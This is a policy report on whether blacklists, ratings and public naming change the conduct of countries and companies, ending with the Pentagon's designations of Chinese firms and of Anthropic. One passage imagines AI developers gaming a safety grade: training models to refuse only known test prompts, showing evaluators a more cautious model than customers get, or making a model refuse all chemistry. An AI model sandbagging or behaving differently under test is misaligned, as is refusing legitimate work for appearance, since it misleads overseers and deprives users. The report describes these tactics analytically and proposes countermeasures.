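The EU may have wanted its blacklist to do more than change tax havens' behaviour. *The EU and the Politics of Blacklisting Tax Havens* (Arel-Bundock, Crasnic and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with officials and campaigners and concludes that the list served more to define the problem, strengthen the European Commission's bargaining position and influence public opinion than to make havens comply. If this is right, the weak results on compliance understate how useful the list was to the EU.

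### Money laundering and the way off the list

FATF's members were slow to accept lists. Its first annual report, in 1991, recorded that they could not agree even to name the countries with good systems. In 2000 they changed course, naming 16 countries and territories within four months and eight more the next year. They stopped adding names after 2002 and had removed all of them by 2006. They then suspended the process, largely because the World Bank and the IMF strongly criticised it. Case-Ruchala and Nance describe the results as mixed, since some listed countries complied, some complied in part and some did not.

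The present system dates from 2010 and gives countries a clearer way to get off the list. Up to 2020, FATF had called on its members to take countermeasures only against Iran and North Korea. Most other countries with serious weaknesses go on what outsiders call the grey list. According to FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026), a country on this list has committed to fix the weaknesses FATF identified within agreed timeframes, and FATF monitors its progress. In the cost model, this agreed plan raises the chance that a change in conduct will lead to delisting. It also tells the government which change to make. DJI said the Pentagon failed to tell it this.

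Countries are put on the grey list only after a high-level political commitment to reform, so a high rate of reform among them partly reflects that commitment, not just the effect of being listed. A fair test would compare them with countries that made the same commitment without being named, but there are few of these.

The best evidence that FATF's lists changed laws comes from *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse 2019), which found that listing significantly increased the number of states with laws against financing terrorism. Morse attributes this to international banks, which moved money away from listed countries and made it costly for their governments to do nothing.

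The claim about banks has not held up well. Morse compared foreign banks' dealings with countries during quarters when the countries were listed and quarters when they were not, from 2010 to 2015, adjusting for other economic conditions. Case-Ruchala and Nance repeated the analysis and found that it covered only 10 of the 47 listed countries, because the model discarded every quarter with a missing figure. The adjustments made little difference among those ten. When Case-Ruchala and Nance left them out to include all 47 countries, the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. They also found no effect on foreign investment in shares and bonds. Without the adjustments, however, the 47-country comparison could miss a loss if a country's economy happened to be improving when FATF listed it. Their work covers only financial flows, so Morse's finding about laws stands.

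Other studies of how FATF's lists affect financial flows also disagree. EU Tax Observatory's *Tax evasion and Swiss bank deposits* summarises a study that compared the growth of these flows before and after listing, in listed and unlisted countries. The study found no significant effect, and its estimate was slightly positive. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an IMF paper by Kida and Paetzold (2021), used a machine-learning technique and found that grey-listing caused a large and significant fall in capital inflows. This technique can adjust only for measured differences between countries. If investors noticed that a government was failing before the data showed it, the resulting fall in inflows would still look like an effect of the list.

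In *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a study for the Inter-American Development Bank, Verastegui Lira (2026) used a cutoff, as Collin had, to compare countries that just crossed the line for listing with those that just missed it. Those that crossed it received less foreign capital, by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. The estimate holds for countries near the line and may not apply to those with much worse systems. Laffitte and Montagner, who reviewed most of the earlier work, judge that blacklists have a real but often modest economic effect.

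The most important result for label design in Verastegui Lira's *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* is that countries recovered only 40 to 70% of the lost inflows after they left the list. She attributes the shortfall to lasting trouble in correspondent banking, the arrangements through which banks make payments for one another across borders. Banks that have closed correspondent accounts may not think it worth reopening them. The cost model assumed that delisting ends the whole loss. If it ends only about half, a listed country has less to gain from reform, and avoiding the list is worth more.

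In these studies, governments reformed even though the evidence of financial harm was mixed. Governments may have prevented losses by reforming early, as in Sharman's account, and those losses would not appear in the data. Officials may also have feared losses that would never have come. Case-Ruchala and Nance note that most FATF insiders consider the lists necessary, whatever the figures on investment. A threat based on a mistaken belief can work for years, but it may weaken once countries learn from one another that listing does little financial harm.

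There is similar evidence on human trafficking. The US State Department publishes an annual report that places countries in tiers by their efforts against it. According to Collin, Kelley and Simmons (2015) found that countries listed in the report were more likely to criminalise trafficking afterwards. The department chooses whom to criticise, so the comparison is fair only among countries that had no such law at the start and were equally likely to pass one. A criminal law is also easier to pass than to enforce, and the finding does not show whether police arrested more traffickers, just as membership of the Inclusive Framework does not show whether companies paid more tax.

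### Shaming and defiance

The evidence on naming and shaming over human rights is less encouraging. Hafner-Burton (2008) found that governments publicly criticised for abuses often continued them and sometimes increased them. Arel-Bundock and colleagues summarise two explanations from this research. Publicity may threaten a government's hold on power, so it represses its opponents harder, or armed groups may use terror to win the world's attention, and the government then cracks down on them.

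Studies of mass killing, by contrast, have found that naming and shaming can reduce its severity (Krain 2012; DeMeritt 2012). The disagreement may come partly from the selection problem, which can bias the two kinds of study in opposite directions. Campaigners pay most attention to countries where abuses are getting worse, so abuses will often keep rising after the publicity even if it had no effect. Attention also brings investigators, who find abuses that had gone unrecorded. With genocide, the outside world may react only when the killing is near its worst, and killing at its peak can only stay level or decline. Shaming would then appear to work even if it did nothing.

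Who does the shaming also seems to matter. Arel-Bundock and colleagues cite research suggesting that some critics have more influence because people trust their judgement, or because they can withdraw money that the shamed government needs. Hendrix and Wong (2013) found that the kind of government matters too. Leaders in democracies and partly democratic states were less likely than autocrats to change course, perhaps because they could better estimate how much ignoring the criticism would hurt them at home.

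Governments can also defy a blacklist together, since it puts them in the same position. Opponents of the OECD's list called the proposed sanctions an attack on each country's right to set its own taxes. They pointed out that Luxembourg and Switzerland, both OECD members, had refused to be bound by the project. They also objected to the phrase "harmful tax competition" until the OECD, which favours competition, replaced it with "harmful tax practices". LSE Business Review reports that the OECD had to abandon key parts of the project because of such arguments. The OECD was vulnerable to them because it had little besides its reputation as a neutral expert to enforce its list with.

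Citizens may be less defiant than their governments. Arel-Bundock and colleagues ran a survey experiment in Switzerland, a low-tax country that the EU had kept on its grey list from December 2017 to October 2019. They found that naming and shaming and the threat of economic sanctions each modestly increased support for tax reform. An experiment avoids the selection problem, because the researchers decide who reads what. But people may not vote the way they answer a survey, and the Swiss might react differently to an accusation of torture than to one about taxes.

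### From countries to companies

The findings on countries do not transfer directly to AI developers. Governments mostly responded with steps that outsiders could see and that required little at first, such as joining a forum or passing a law. Developers could respond similarly by signing a code or publishing a safety policy. But anyone can read a country's laws, while only the developer sees most of how it trains and tests a model. If a label came with a request for changes inside the company, that request would be harder to follow up than the EU's were, unless the developer gives outsiders access or releases the model's parameters.

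Countries on the FATF and EU grey lists also had specific problems to fix, and officials checked whether they had fixed them. Their record is therefore a poor guide to the effects of labels based on status, such as the Pentagon's listing of Chinese developers for their ties to a ministry.

A company also has options that a country lacks, such as leaving the market of the government that labelled it or asking a court to cancel the label. The tax havens won their public debate with the OECD by embarrassing it, but a developer with a good legal argument can go to court instead.

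Companies may be more sensitive to labels than countries, because a company's managers answer to the shareholders who bear the loss. Any losses to a listed country are spread across its economy, and the officials who could change the law may not feel them. Rusina (2020) found that companies exposed to the listed countries lost $56 billion in market value when the EU published its first blacklist, although the countries themselves showed no detectable fall in foreign investment or offshore deposits. The weak effects on countries' finances therefore do not imply that labels would affect companies equally weakly. A bank that already knows its client well may learn little from a warning about the client's country, but it could learn more from a warning about the client itself.

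A label's effect also depends on how powerful the labeller is relative to the labelled. The lists fell heavily on small economies. The EU left its own members off, and according to IFC Review it also spared the United States, which had repeatedly refused to meet its standard on sharing tax information automatically. Leading AI developers are more like the countries left off the lists. They have money, lawyers and often the support of a powerful home government, so what Mauritius did to protect its banking business tells us little about what Alibaba will do.

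Collin could test the EU's list because it was based on published scores for 160 countries and territories, dozens of which scored close to the cutoffs. Governments have labelled only a handful of AI developers and have not published scores for those they didn't label.

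## What public ratings and naming did to the conduct of companies

Regulators and rating agencies have publicly named or graded thousands of companies, so researchers can often compare a company that got a bad mark with a similar one that didn't. None of this research is about AI developers. The companies studied run factories, building sites, restaurants, hospitals and financial businesses, and many were also fined. Still, the studies help show who has to react before a company changes, and whether it then improves its conduct or only its grade.

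### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

The strongest study concerns the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US agency that inspects workplaces for hazards. In May 2009, OSHA headquarters told regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above a cutoff of $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the others. The releases described the violations and fines, and the agency sent them to local newspapers and trade publications. David Michaels, who ran the agency, called the policy "regulation by shaming".

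*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) applied Collin's method to this cutoff. It compared workplaces fined slightly above the cutoff with workplaces fined slightly below it, which were less likely to appear in the local newspaper. The agency never announced the cutoff, so employers could not negotiate their fines to stay below it, and fines did not bunch there.

Johnson looked mainly at other workplaces in the same sector and within five kilometres, whose managers and workers were the most likely to read the news. An earlier version of the paper (Johnson 2017) gives the calculation. Regional offices followed the press release rule loosely, so crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only about 26 percentage points. Over the next three years, inspectors found 0.45 fewer violations per inspection near workplaces just above the cutoff than near those just below it. Dividing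 0.45 by 0.26 gives the effect of an actual press release, about 1.7 fewer violations per inspection. This is a 73% fall from the average of 2.36 near workplaces just below the cutoff.

A press release might also change which workplaces inspectors visit, for instance by prompting complaints. Johnson therefore repeated the analysis using only inspections the agency had planned in advance, and the result barely changed. The analysis also found no effect at false cutoffs, set at amounts that had no significance for the agency. Serious accidents fell too. Inspections prompted by a death or by the hospitalisation of three or more workers were 47% less common near workplaces just above the cutoff, though this estimate is less precise.

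For comparison, earlier research found that an inspection reduces later violations at the inspected workplace by 28 to 48%. Johnson estimates that the agency would need 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release. The estimate in the earlier version of the paper was 40, but it covered only workplaces within five kilometres. The table combines the estimates for wider areas from Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020) with other results from the 2017 version.

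| Workplaces | Effect of one press release on violations |
|---|---|
| Same sector, within 5 km | 73% fewer |
| Same sector, within 10 km | About 36% fewer |
| Same sector, within 50 km | About 30% fewer |
| Other sectors, at any of these distances | No clear effect |
| Same sector, within 5 km, where unions are strong | 3.9 fewer per inspection |
| Same sector, within 5 km, where unions are weak | No clear effect |

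The press releases had more effect in areas with strong unions, which suggests that employers feared their workers' reaction. Workers can use a press release about a neighbouring workplace to argue for safer conditions, but only if they have bargaining power. Strong unions in the area helped even at workplaces without a union. According to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), local news coverage made the releases more effective.

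Another possibility is that managers learned that the agency was handing out large fines. Johnson reasoned that managers who took the news as a sign of the agency's priorities would fix the hazards described in the release, but found that other kinds of violation fell at least as much. This result does not rule out a general fear of inspectors. The neighbours also read about the fine as well as the hazard, and might have worried less about a hazard that had brought no fine.

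The companies that the agency named also seem to have improved their compliance, but inspectors returned to few of them, and Johnson treats the estimate as only suggestive. Most of the measured benefit came from companies that had not been caught, which supports the earlier argument that the threat of a label may improve conduct more than the label itself.

### Naming that did not shame

Naming companies can have much less effect. Judith van Erp (2011), in *Naming without shaming*, studied the Dutch Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM), which publishes the penalties it imposes. The publications deterred companies that had not been named, but far fewer of them in the capital market than among financial intermediaries, which sell products such as loans and insurance on behalf of others. Van Erp concluded that publication weakened the effect of the regulator's enforcement in both markets.

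The reasons differed. Intermediaries felt that the regulator was branding them as bad people, and some became defiant. In the capital market, the publications read like technical guidance, so companies took the offences less seriously and saw the regulator as powerless. *Messy Business* (Van Erp, 2013) found that newspapers covered offences by banks and capital market firms as a power struggle with the regulator, without clearly condemning the offences. The AFM describes a public statement as "neutral and informative in nature". These are case studies, so they can explain how companies understood the publications but cannot measure how many offences the publications prevented.

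The criminologist John Braithwaite's 1989 distinction between two kinds of shaming helps explain the defiance. One condemns an act while expressing trust that the offender will do better, and the other condemns the offender. In the research review *Shaming and Compliance*, Van Erp (2021) prefers shaming that lets the offender regain good standing. Australian taxpayers who felt stigmatised when the tax office pursued them were more likely to report evading tax later, though the survey could not establish which caused which. If the same holds for AI developers, a report that a model fails certain tests should meet less defiance than a statement that its developer is a security risk.

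Slovenia's tax list separates the effect of threatening to name debtors more clearly from the effect of naming them. In April 2013 the government began publishing online the names of businesses and self-employed people who owed more than €5,000 in tax. According to van Erp's review, Dwenger and Treber (2018) found that taxpayers cut their debts by 8.5% before the first list appeared, mostly in industries that sell to consumers. But 96% of the businesses on the first list were also on the second. This does not prove that being named had no effect on them, because businesses that could easily pay had already done so and the rest may have had no money.

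Perez-Truglia and Troiano tested the threat in an experiment in three US states, again on tax debts but with individuals instead of companies. Everyone received a letter listing their own debt beside those of other people nearby, and some letters added that neighbours would receive the list too. The added threat increased payment among people who owed up to $2,500, but not among those who owed more. The researchers suggest that people with larger debts could not pay, or did not think their good name was worth that much. The cost model predicts this result when the cost of change, c, rises while the cost of the label stays the same.

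Van Erp counts tobacco, weapons and gambling companies among those that can stay profitable with a bad reputation, because the people they deal with do not mind. Research on Wall Street banks found that a bad reputation can even attract business, when clients take deviance as a sign of boldness. For other companies, a scandal can drive away the customers and investors whose money they need for new equipment or more staff. In the cost model, a label with this effect would raise c as well as H, so a harsher label could make improvement less likely.

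### Environmental grades

Ratings, unlike naming, cover good companies as well as the worst. The American firm KLD Research & Analytics rated companies' environmental and social records for investors who wanted to avoid irresponsible businesses. In *How firms respond to being rated*, Chatterji and Toffel (2010) studied how several hundred companies responded when KLD widened its coverage. Companies with poor environmental ratings then cut their toxic emissions more than companies with good ratings or none. These cuts came mainly from companies in heavily regulated industries and from those that still had cheap ways to improve.

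KLD decided when to widen its coverage, so companies' own changes did not cause them to be rated. The selection problem still affects the grades themselves, because some heavy polluters would have improved without a rating. The difference between regulated and unregulated industries also has two possible explanations. Managers in a regulated industry may care more about their environmental record, or they may fear that a bad rating will bring inspectors.

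Companies also responded to the rating of their competitors. Sharkey and Bromley (2015), in *Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?*, tracked the pollution of rated and unrated manufacturers as KLD rated more of their peers. According to Chicago Booth's summary, *One way to tame polluters*, rated companies cut emissions further when their peers were also rated, and rated peers could affect unrated companies too. The size of these effects depended on local regulation and competition.

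A good rating can lead a company to do less. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (2022) reports that companies KLD rated as generous in the early 1990s later cut their giving by about a quarter. Perhaps they felt they had done enough, or worried that shareholders would see generosity as waste. An AI developer whose investors want faster releases might similarly worry about a reputation for caution.

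The closest parallel to a label without a penalty is PROPER, which Indonesia's environment agency launched in June 1995. It graded factories on water pollution with five colours: gold and green for doing better than the law required, blue for compliance, and red and black for violation. *What Kinds of Firms Are More Sensitive to Public Disclosure Programs* (Garcia, Afsah and Sterner, 2008) describes PROPER as having no deterrents or incentives beyond the publicity. The agency at first announced only the five green factories and gave the others six months before naming them. In those months the number of black factories fell from six to three and red ones from 115 to 108, according to World Bank research from 1997.

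The early response was modest, but it continued. Development Asia's *Reducing Upstream Waste through Public Disclosure* reports that the share of factories in compliance rose from 35% to 51% by March 1997. *Public Disclosure of Industrial Pollution* (García López, Sterner and Afsah, 2009) compares rated factories with a control group and estimates that the programme cut two standard measures of water pollution by about 32%. Factories with poor records responded most. Foreign-owned factories responded more than private domestic ones, and factories in densely populated areas responded more than those elsewhere. These results cover less than three years because the programme collapsed in 1998 during the Asian financial crisis, though the government later revived it.

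PROPER shows that publicity can change conduct without new state penalties. But its grades measured compliance with existing legal limits, and the agency had inspected the factories. A red grade was therefore an official finding that the factory was breaking the law. Most labels on AI developers are not findings of this kind.

Disclosure also has less effect as public attention fades. In the United States, an official inventory of factories' toxic emissions attracted great publicity in its early years, and emissions fell by half within a decade. Other pollution rules changed in those years, so the inventory was not the only cause. According to van Erp's review, the improvement levelled off as the volume of information grew and the press lost interest. Campa (2018) found that plants whose emissions appeared in newspapers cut them by 29% more than plants that newspapers did not cover.

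### Restaurant grades and a result that fell apart

For years, the standard example of a successful public grade was the hygiene card in Los Angeles County restaurant windows. The county began issuing the grades in 1998, with an A for an inspection score of 90 or more, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose and that customers began to favour cleaner restaurants.

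Scores could have risen because inspectors had become more lenient, especially with restaurants one point short of an A. So Jin and Leslie also looked at hospital admissions for foodborne illness, data that neither restaurants nor inspectors could manipulate. Comparing Los Angeles with the rest of California, they estimated that grading had cut these admissions by 20%. Many later writers on public disclosure relied on this figure.

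Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, re-examined the question with more hospital data and records of illnesses that doctors must report, and found that the 20% effect did not hold up. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before grading began, so illness there would have fallen afterwards even without grading. They found the same "effect" when they ran the same analysis on other Southern California counties, which had not changed their restaurant grading.

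The cards may still have worked. Van Erp cites several studies in which hygiene improved after authorities put scores on restaurant doors, and compliance was higher where owners expected a bad score to hurt sales. But most of those studies measure hygiene with the inspectors' own scores, and the best-known evidence that customers' health improved has not held up. A government that labels an AI developer after a scandal will face the same problem in judging the label's effect, because incidents will probably become rarer after an unusually bad period whether or not the label works.

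### Better grades without better conduct

A company can raise its grade by changing whatever the rater measures. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published the death rates of heart bypass patients by hospital and, in some cases, by surgeon. Hannan and colleagues reported in 1994 that New York's death rate, adjusted for how ill the patients were, fell from 4.17% in 1989 to 2.45% in 1992. The fall appeared to be a success for public grading.

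A surgeon can lower their death rate without operating any better. Suppose a surgeon treats 90 patients who each have a 1% risk of dying and 10 who each have a 20% risk. The expected death rate is 2.9%, but it falls to 1% if the surgeon turns away the 10 riskiest patients. Adjusting for illness reduces this advantage but does not remove it, because a surgeon examining a patient can notice things that the official form leaves out. Two patients may both have a 5% risk on paper while the surgeon can tell that one has a 2% risk and the other 8%. If the surgeon accepts only patients like the first, the expected death rate is less than half of what the adjustment predicts.

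Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, looked for this behaviour in national records from Medicare, the US public insurance for older people. They compared New York and Pennsylvania with other states before and after the reports. They followed everyone admitted with a heart attack, whether or not a surgeon later operated, since hospitals cannot choose who has a heart attack. Surgery shifted towards healthier patients. The reports led to better matching of patients with hospitals, but overall spending rose and health got worse, particularly for the sickest patients. The researchers concluded that the reports did harm, at least in the short run.

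The same thing could happen to a public grade for AI models. In a hypothetical case, a government agency sends each model 1,000 requests for help with something harmful and publishes the share that the model answers. One developer's model answers 20%. The developer works out what sort of request the agency uses and trains the model to refuse it, and the published figure falls to 2%. The model still answers 19% of harmful requests that are worded differently, so it is almost as easy to misuse as before.

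The developer could also get the better figure by giving the agency a more cautious version of the model than its customers use, much as Volkswagen cleaned up its cars' exhaust only during emissions tests. Or it could make the model refuse every question about chemistry. Students and chemists would then lose a useful tool so that the developer could look safer, which would be like a hospital turning away sick patients to improve its rating.

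An agency can make cheating harder by keeping its test requests secret and replacing them each round, but secrecy also makes it harder for a company to know what to fix. The agency could publish the kinds of harm it tests for but not the exact requests, much as De Mooy suggests for classified tests. It could also test the version that customers use, without telling the developer when.

Positive ratings may be especially easy to earn without good conduct. *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?*, by Chatterji, Levine and Toffel, compared KLD's ratings with companies' pollution and legal violations. KLD's environmental "concerns" summarised a company's past record fairly well, and companies with more of them polluted slightly more in later years. Its "strengths" did not predict pollution or violations. Companies can earn strengths by adopting policies and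 programmes, which is easier than cutting emissions.

### Would AI developers respond as these companies did?

Chatterji and Toffel found that companies improved most reliably when improvement was cheap. An AI developer could cheaply block a known method of tricking a model or publish test results it already has. Delaying a new model for more testing is expensive if competitors release theirs in the meantime. In the earlier example, a company that could count on delisting would spend at most $56 million on changes. It would delay a release by at most five weeks if each week cost $10 million, and by less than a week if each cost $60 million. Labels are therefore more likely to get developers to fix small faults than to delay releases.

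The effect in regulated industries suggests that public grades work partly because an authority could follow them with harsher action. American AI developers face few binding safety rules, so a poor test result seldom means they have broken one. The European Union's AI Act already places duties on developers of general-purpose models, and a poor grade could lead to an investigation. The same label might therefore have more effect in Europe, though it would be hard to tell how much of that effect came from publicity rather than the threat of enforcement.

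The tax and pollution studies found the strongest responses among companies that sell to consumers. Like them, makers of popular chatbots have well-known names. But the effect Johnson found shrank with distance, and AI developers sell to customers around the world who may not read, believe or care about one government's announcements. A label from Washington could even count in a company's favor in a country that distrusts the US government. Van Erp (2008), in *Reputational Sanctions in Private and Public Regulation*, argues more generally that the conditions that make reputation powerful in private markets are often missing when a public regulator tries to use it.

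Johnson's results also suggest that labels may work through workers as well as customers. Employers near a named workplace changed their conduct where workers had bargaining power, and AI researchers have a great deal of it because several rich companies want to hire them. In a study of Australian nursing homes, Makkai and Braithwaite (1994) found that bad press influenced managers only if it mattered to their professional peers, family, neighbours and friends. A label that AI researchers respected might therefore influence a developer more than one that made the developer's shares fall for a day. However, researchers do not always side with the government. Researchers at OpenAI and Google, for example, supported Anthropic in court.

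Comparable measurement is the condition that AI developers meet least well. Inspectors can count missing guardrails in any factory, and a laboratory can measure pollution in milligrams per litre. But experts disagree on how to measure a model's safety, and the result can depend on how testers word their requests and which version of the model they test. A developer with a bad result can therefore dispute the test instead of fixing the model, and outsiders will struggle to tell whether the objection is sound.

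The small number of leading AI developers both helps and hinders a labeller. OSHA could reach only a tiny share of eight million workplaces, so it depended on employers reading about one another. AI developers watch each other closely, and a label on one will reach the rest within hours. A government could also grade every leading developer at once, as the private groups that publish scorecards of AI companies try to do, and Sharkey and Bromley's results suggest that each would then respond more strongly. But a label on one developer can deter only a few others, and a government that relies on a developer for its software may hesitate to grade it badly. Rivals also have to believe that they could be labelled next, and a list of Chinese military companies gives an American developer no such reason to improve.

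## Two Pentagon designations of AI companies

The Pentagon has applied two different designations to AI companies. Its list of "Chinese military companies" began in 2021 with almost no direct legal effect, and a contracting ban took effect five years later. Its designation of Anthropic as a "supply chain risk" in early 2026 carried a ban from the start. Comparing the two gives only a rough idea of what a ban adds to a label, because the listed companies Alibaba and Baidu come from a country that the US government treats as a rival, while Anthropic was a Pentagon supplier.

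### Who goes on the Chinese list

The Deputy Secretary of Defense decides which companies go on the list. The Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) gives three conditions that each company must meet. It must have a qualifying tie to the Chinese military or certain other state bodies, or contribute to "military-civil fusion", China's policy of moving technology between civilian companies and the armed forces. It must do some commercial business, such as manufacturing or exporting. It must also operate in the United States, directly or indirectly. The ten entities that the Pentagon removed in June 2026 did not meet the third condition. At least four of them belong to groups that stayed on the list, including the oil company CNOOC and the shipping company COSCO, so their removal is not evidence that a company can get off the list by changing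 its conduct.

The Pentagon gave its reasons for each listing in a sentence or two. It gave the same reasons for Alibaba, Baidu and the Chinese AI developer SenseTime, saying that each is "indirectly affiliated" with the commission that supervises China's state-owned companies, and that each contributes to military-civil fusion because it is affiliated with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. For Tencent, it cited only an indirect affiliation with the Chinese army. The Pentagon did not explain in the notice what these affiliations consist of, and none of its reasons concerns the safety of the companies' AI models.

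Some of the other reasons come from titles that Chinese officials award. The Pentagon listed the drone maker Autel Robotics only because China had named it a "Little Giant", a title for specialised smaller companies. It cited a similar title, "Single Champion", against DJI. A company could in principle give up a title, so these reasons depend on conduct a little more than ties to a ministry do. The company could then use the Pentagon's reconsideration procedure, which lets a listed company submit evidence that the circumstances behind its listing no longer apply.

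ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a Chinese chipmaker, spent more than a year asking the Pentagon to reconsider the company's January 2025 listing, according to RadarOnline's *Pete Hegseth Hit With Lawsuit Over Pentagon's Stunning Chinese Military Blacklist U-Turn* (2026), which draws on CXMT's court papers. CXMT disputed, among other evidence, an advertisement that called its products "military grade", which it blamed on an unauthorised distributor. On February 13, 2026, the Pentagon posted a notice that CXMT should come off the list, then withdrew it the same day.

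CXMT says that officials refused to tell it what had changed and eventually stopped replying. In June the Pentagon listed CXMT again, and the company says the decision rested largely on information the Pentagon already had in February. CXMT has not proved its suggestion that the White House intervened for political reasons. But the February reversal was public, and it gave other companies little reason to trust the procedure.

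Alibaba's case shows that a change of conduct might help little. According to Global Voices' *Alibaba sues Pentagon to denounce being classified as a Chinese military affiliate* (2026), the evidence the Pentagon gave the court consists mostly of news reports, some about how Alibaba censors its own platforms and sells filtering software to other companies. Alibaba replied that every company operating in China, including American ones, has to obey Chinese law.

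Alibaba could stop selling the software, but Chinese law would still require it to find and delete prohibited content on its own services. Its affiliation with the ministry, the Pentagon's stated reason for the designation, would also remain. In the cost model, c would include breaking Chinese law, and q would still be close to zero.

### From a label to a ban

An earlier list was harsher. According to DLA Piper, Section 1237 of a 1998 defence law let the President use emergency economic powers against "Communist Chinese military companies". In November 2020 President Trump used such powers to bar Americans from investing in companies on the list. The Pentagon added the phone maker Xiaomi in January 2021. Xiaomi sued, and in March a federal judge blocked the listing because the evidence was too weak. That evidence was largely Xiaomi's investment in 5G and AI and a state award to its founder.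 In May the Pentagon agreed to remove the company.

Xiaomi's lawsuit therefore freed it from a label that carried a serious penalty. In June 2021 President Biden tied the investment ban to a separate Treasury list. The Pentagon's new list, under Section 1260H, initially carried no penalty of its own.

A listing still created risks for the company's business partners. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) identifies three: federal contracting rules, export restrictions on goods that might reach military users in China, and a higher chance that the Treasury would add the company to its own list. Partners had to decide how far to go to avoid each one.

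The first risk became a rule on June 30, 2026. The Pentagon may no longer make, renew or extend contracts with listed companies or companies they control. Cleary Trade Watch's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026) expected the immediate effect to be limited, given the kind of companies on the list. The second stage, in June 2027, may matter more because it will cover listed companies' products and services that the Pentagon buys indirectly. A contractor that runs part of its service on Alibaba's cloud would then have to examine its own suppliers.

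Tencent was on the Pentagon's list for almost 18 months before the contracting ban began. The Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu on June 8, only three weeks before the ban, so it is impossible to separate the label's effect on them from the ban's in the summer of 2026. Both had also appeared briefly on a February list that was withdrawn, but Congress had already set the date of the ban by then, so that listing does not isolate the label's effect either.

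### How markets and lobbyists reacted

Share prices in Hong Kong moved little the day after the June announcement. *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms* (Howard Liu, 2026) reports that Alibaba fell 1.4% on a weak day for the market and the sensor maker RoboSense fell 0.8%, while Baidu and the carmaker BYD rose by about half a percent. WuXi AppTec fell the most, by 3.7%. It also had the most to lose from another law, which WilmerHale says limits federal money for biotechnology suppliers and affects the drug-services companies on the list. This pattern fits the idea that investors care mostly about the sanctions a listing triggers, but five companies on one day are too few to establish it.

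Alibaba described a wider loss when it sued. Global Times' *Alibaba sues US defense department over 1260H tag* (2026) quotes a company statement that the designation "casts a shadow over every US relationship the company maintains". The company called itself the main gateway to the Chinese market for many American businesses, which suggests it worried more about American merchants and partners than about Pentagon contracts. Such a loss could take years to appear in its accounts.

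Lobbyists reacted fastest, because a separate law bars Pentagon contracts with companies that share lobbyists with a listed company. The Business Times' *Alibaba wins ruling on lobbying ban tied to US blacklisting* reports that Washington's most powerful lobbying firms rushed to drop Alibaba and other Chinese technology companies once the law took effect. Alibaba parted with dozens of lobbyists, according to Fakti's *Alibaba wins legal battle against Pentagon* (2026).

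The firms had to choose between Chinese clients and American defence contractors, and they chose the contractors. The "Chinese military company" label alone had not deterred those that represented companies already on the list, so their departure probably had little to do with their opinion of the clients.

### What the companies did in court

Designated companies have mostly responded by suing, as the cost model predicts when companies cannot get a label removed by making changes. The table lists the main cases and, for comparison, Xiaomi's case under the earlier law.

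| Company | What it challenged | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi | Its 2021 listing under the earlier law | Won an early order; the Pentagon then dropped the listing |
| Hesai, a maker of laser sensors | Its 2024 listing | The Pentagon replaced the listing with a new one; a judge upheld it in 2025 |
| DJI | Its 2022 listing | A judge upheld it in 2025; in August 2026 an appeals court ordered a review of an earlier decision |
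| WuXi AppTec | Its June 2026 listing | Won preliminary protection in August |
| Alibaba | Its June 2026 listing and the lobbying law | Won an early order against the lobbying law in October; listing undecided |
| CXMT | Its relisting in June 2026 | Sued; undecided |
| Two BYD subsidiaries | The lobbying law | Sued in September; undecided |

As Hesai's case shows, a company that disproves the Pentagon's reasons for listing it may be listed again for other reasons. After Hesai sued in 2024, the Pentagon withdrew its original listing and listed the company again on different grounds. By 2026 those grounds included a "Little Giant" title, an affiliation with the industry ministry, and Hesai's location in a zone that the Pentagon links to military-civil fusion.

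Alibaba won a narrow victory. Judge Eumi Lee found that the lobbying law had probably violated the company's right to free speech and to petition the government, because Alibaba had lost chances to put its views to Congress and the administration. She declined to rule on the listing itself until she had examined the Pentagon's evidence. Global Times reports that Baidu also called its listing baseless, but Fakti's October round-up of the lawsuits does not include Baidu.

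None of the companies in the table is known to have cut its ties to a ministry, changed its owners or withdrawn a product because of the list, although Hesai and DJI had well over a year to do so. The companies may value the ties, deny having them, or have seen no prospect of delisting if they broke them. The lawsuits alone don't show which explanation is right. But the Pentagon's published reasons give a company almost no guidance on what it would have to change.

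### The dispute over Claude

The Pentagon told Anthropic exactly what to change. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts that both sides accepted. It calls the Pentagon the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for it. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

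In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform. Officials asked Anthropic to drop its usage limits and accept a clause allowing the military to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the limits but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. These bans were only contract terms, and Anthropic could not see how officials used Claude on military systems or stop them.

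Anthropic's reasons were partly technical. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough to control lethal weapons on its own, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, the company argued that a promise to obey the law would not be enough, because AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it disagreed.

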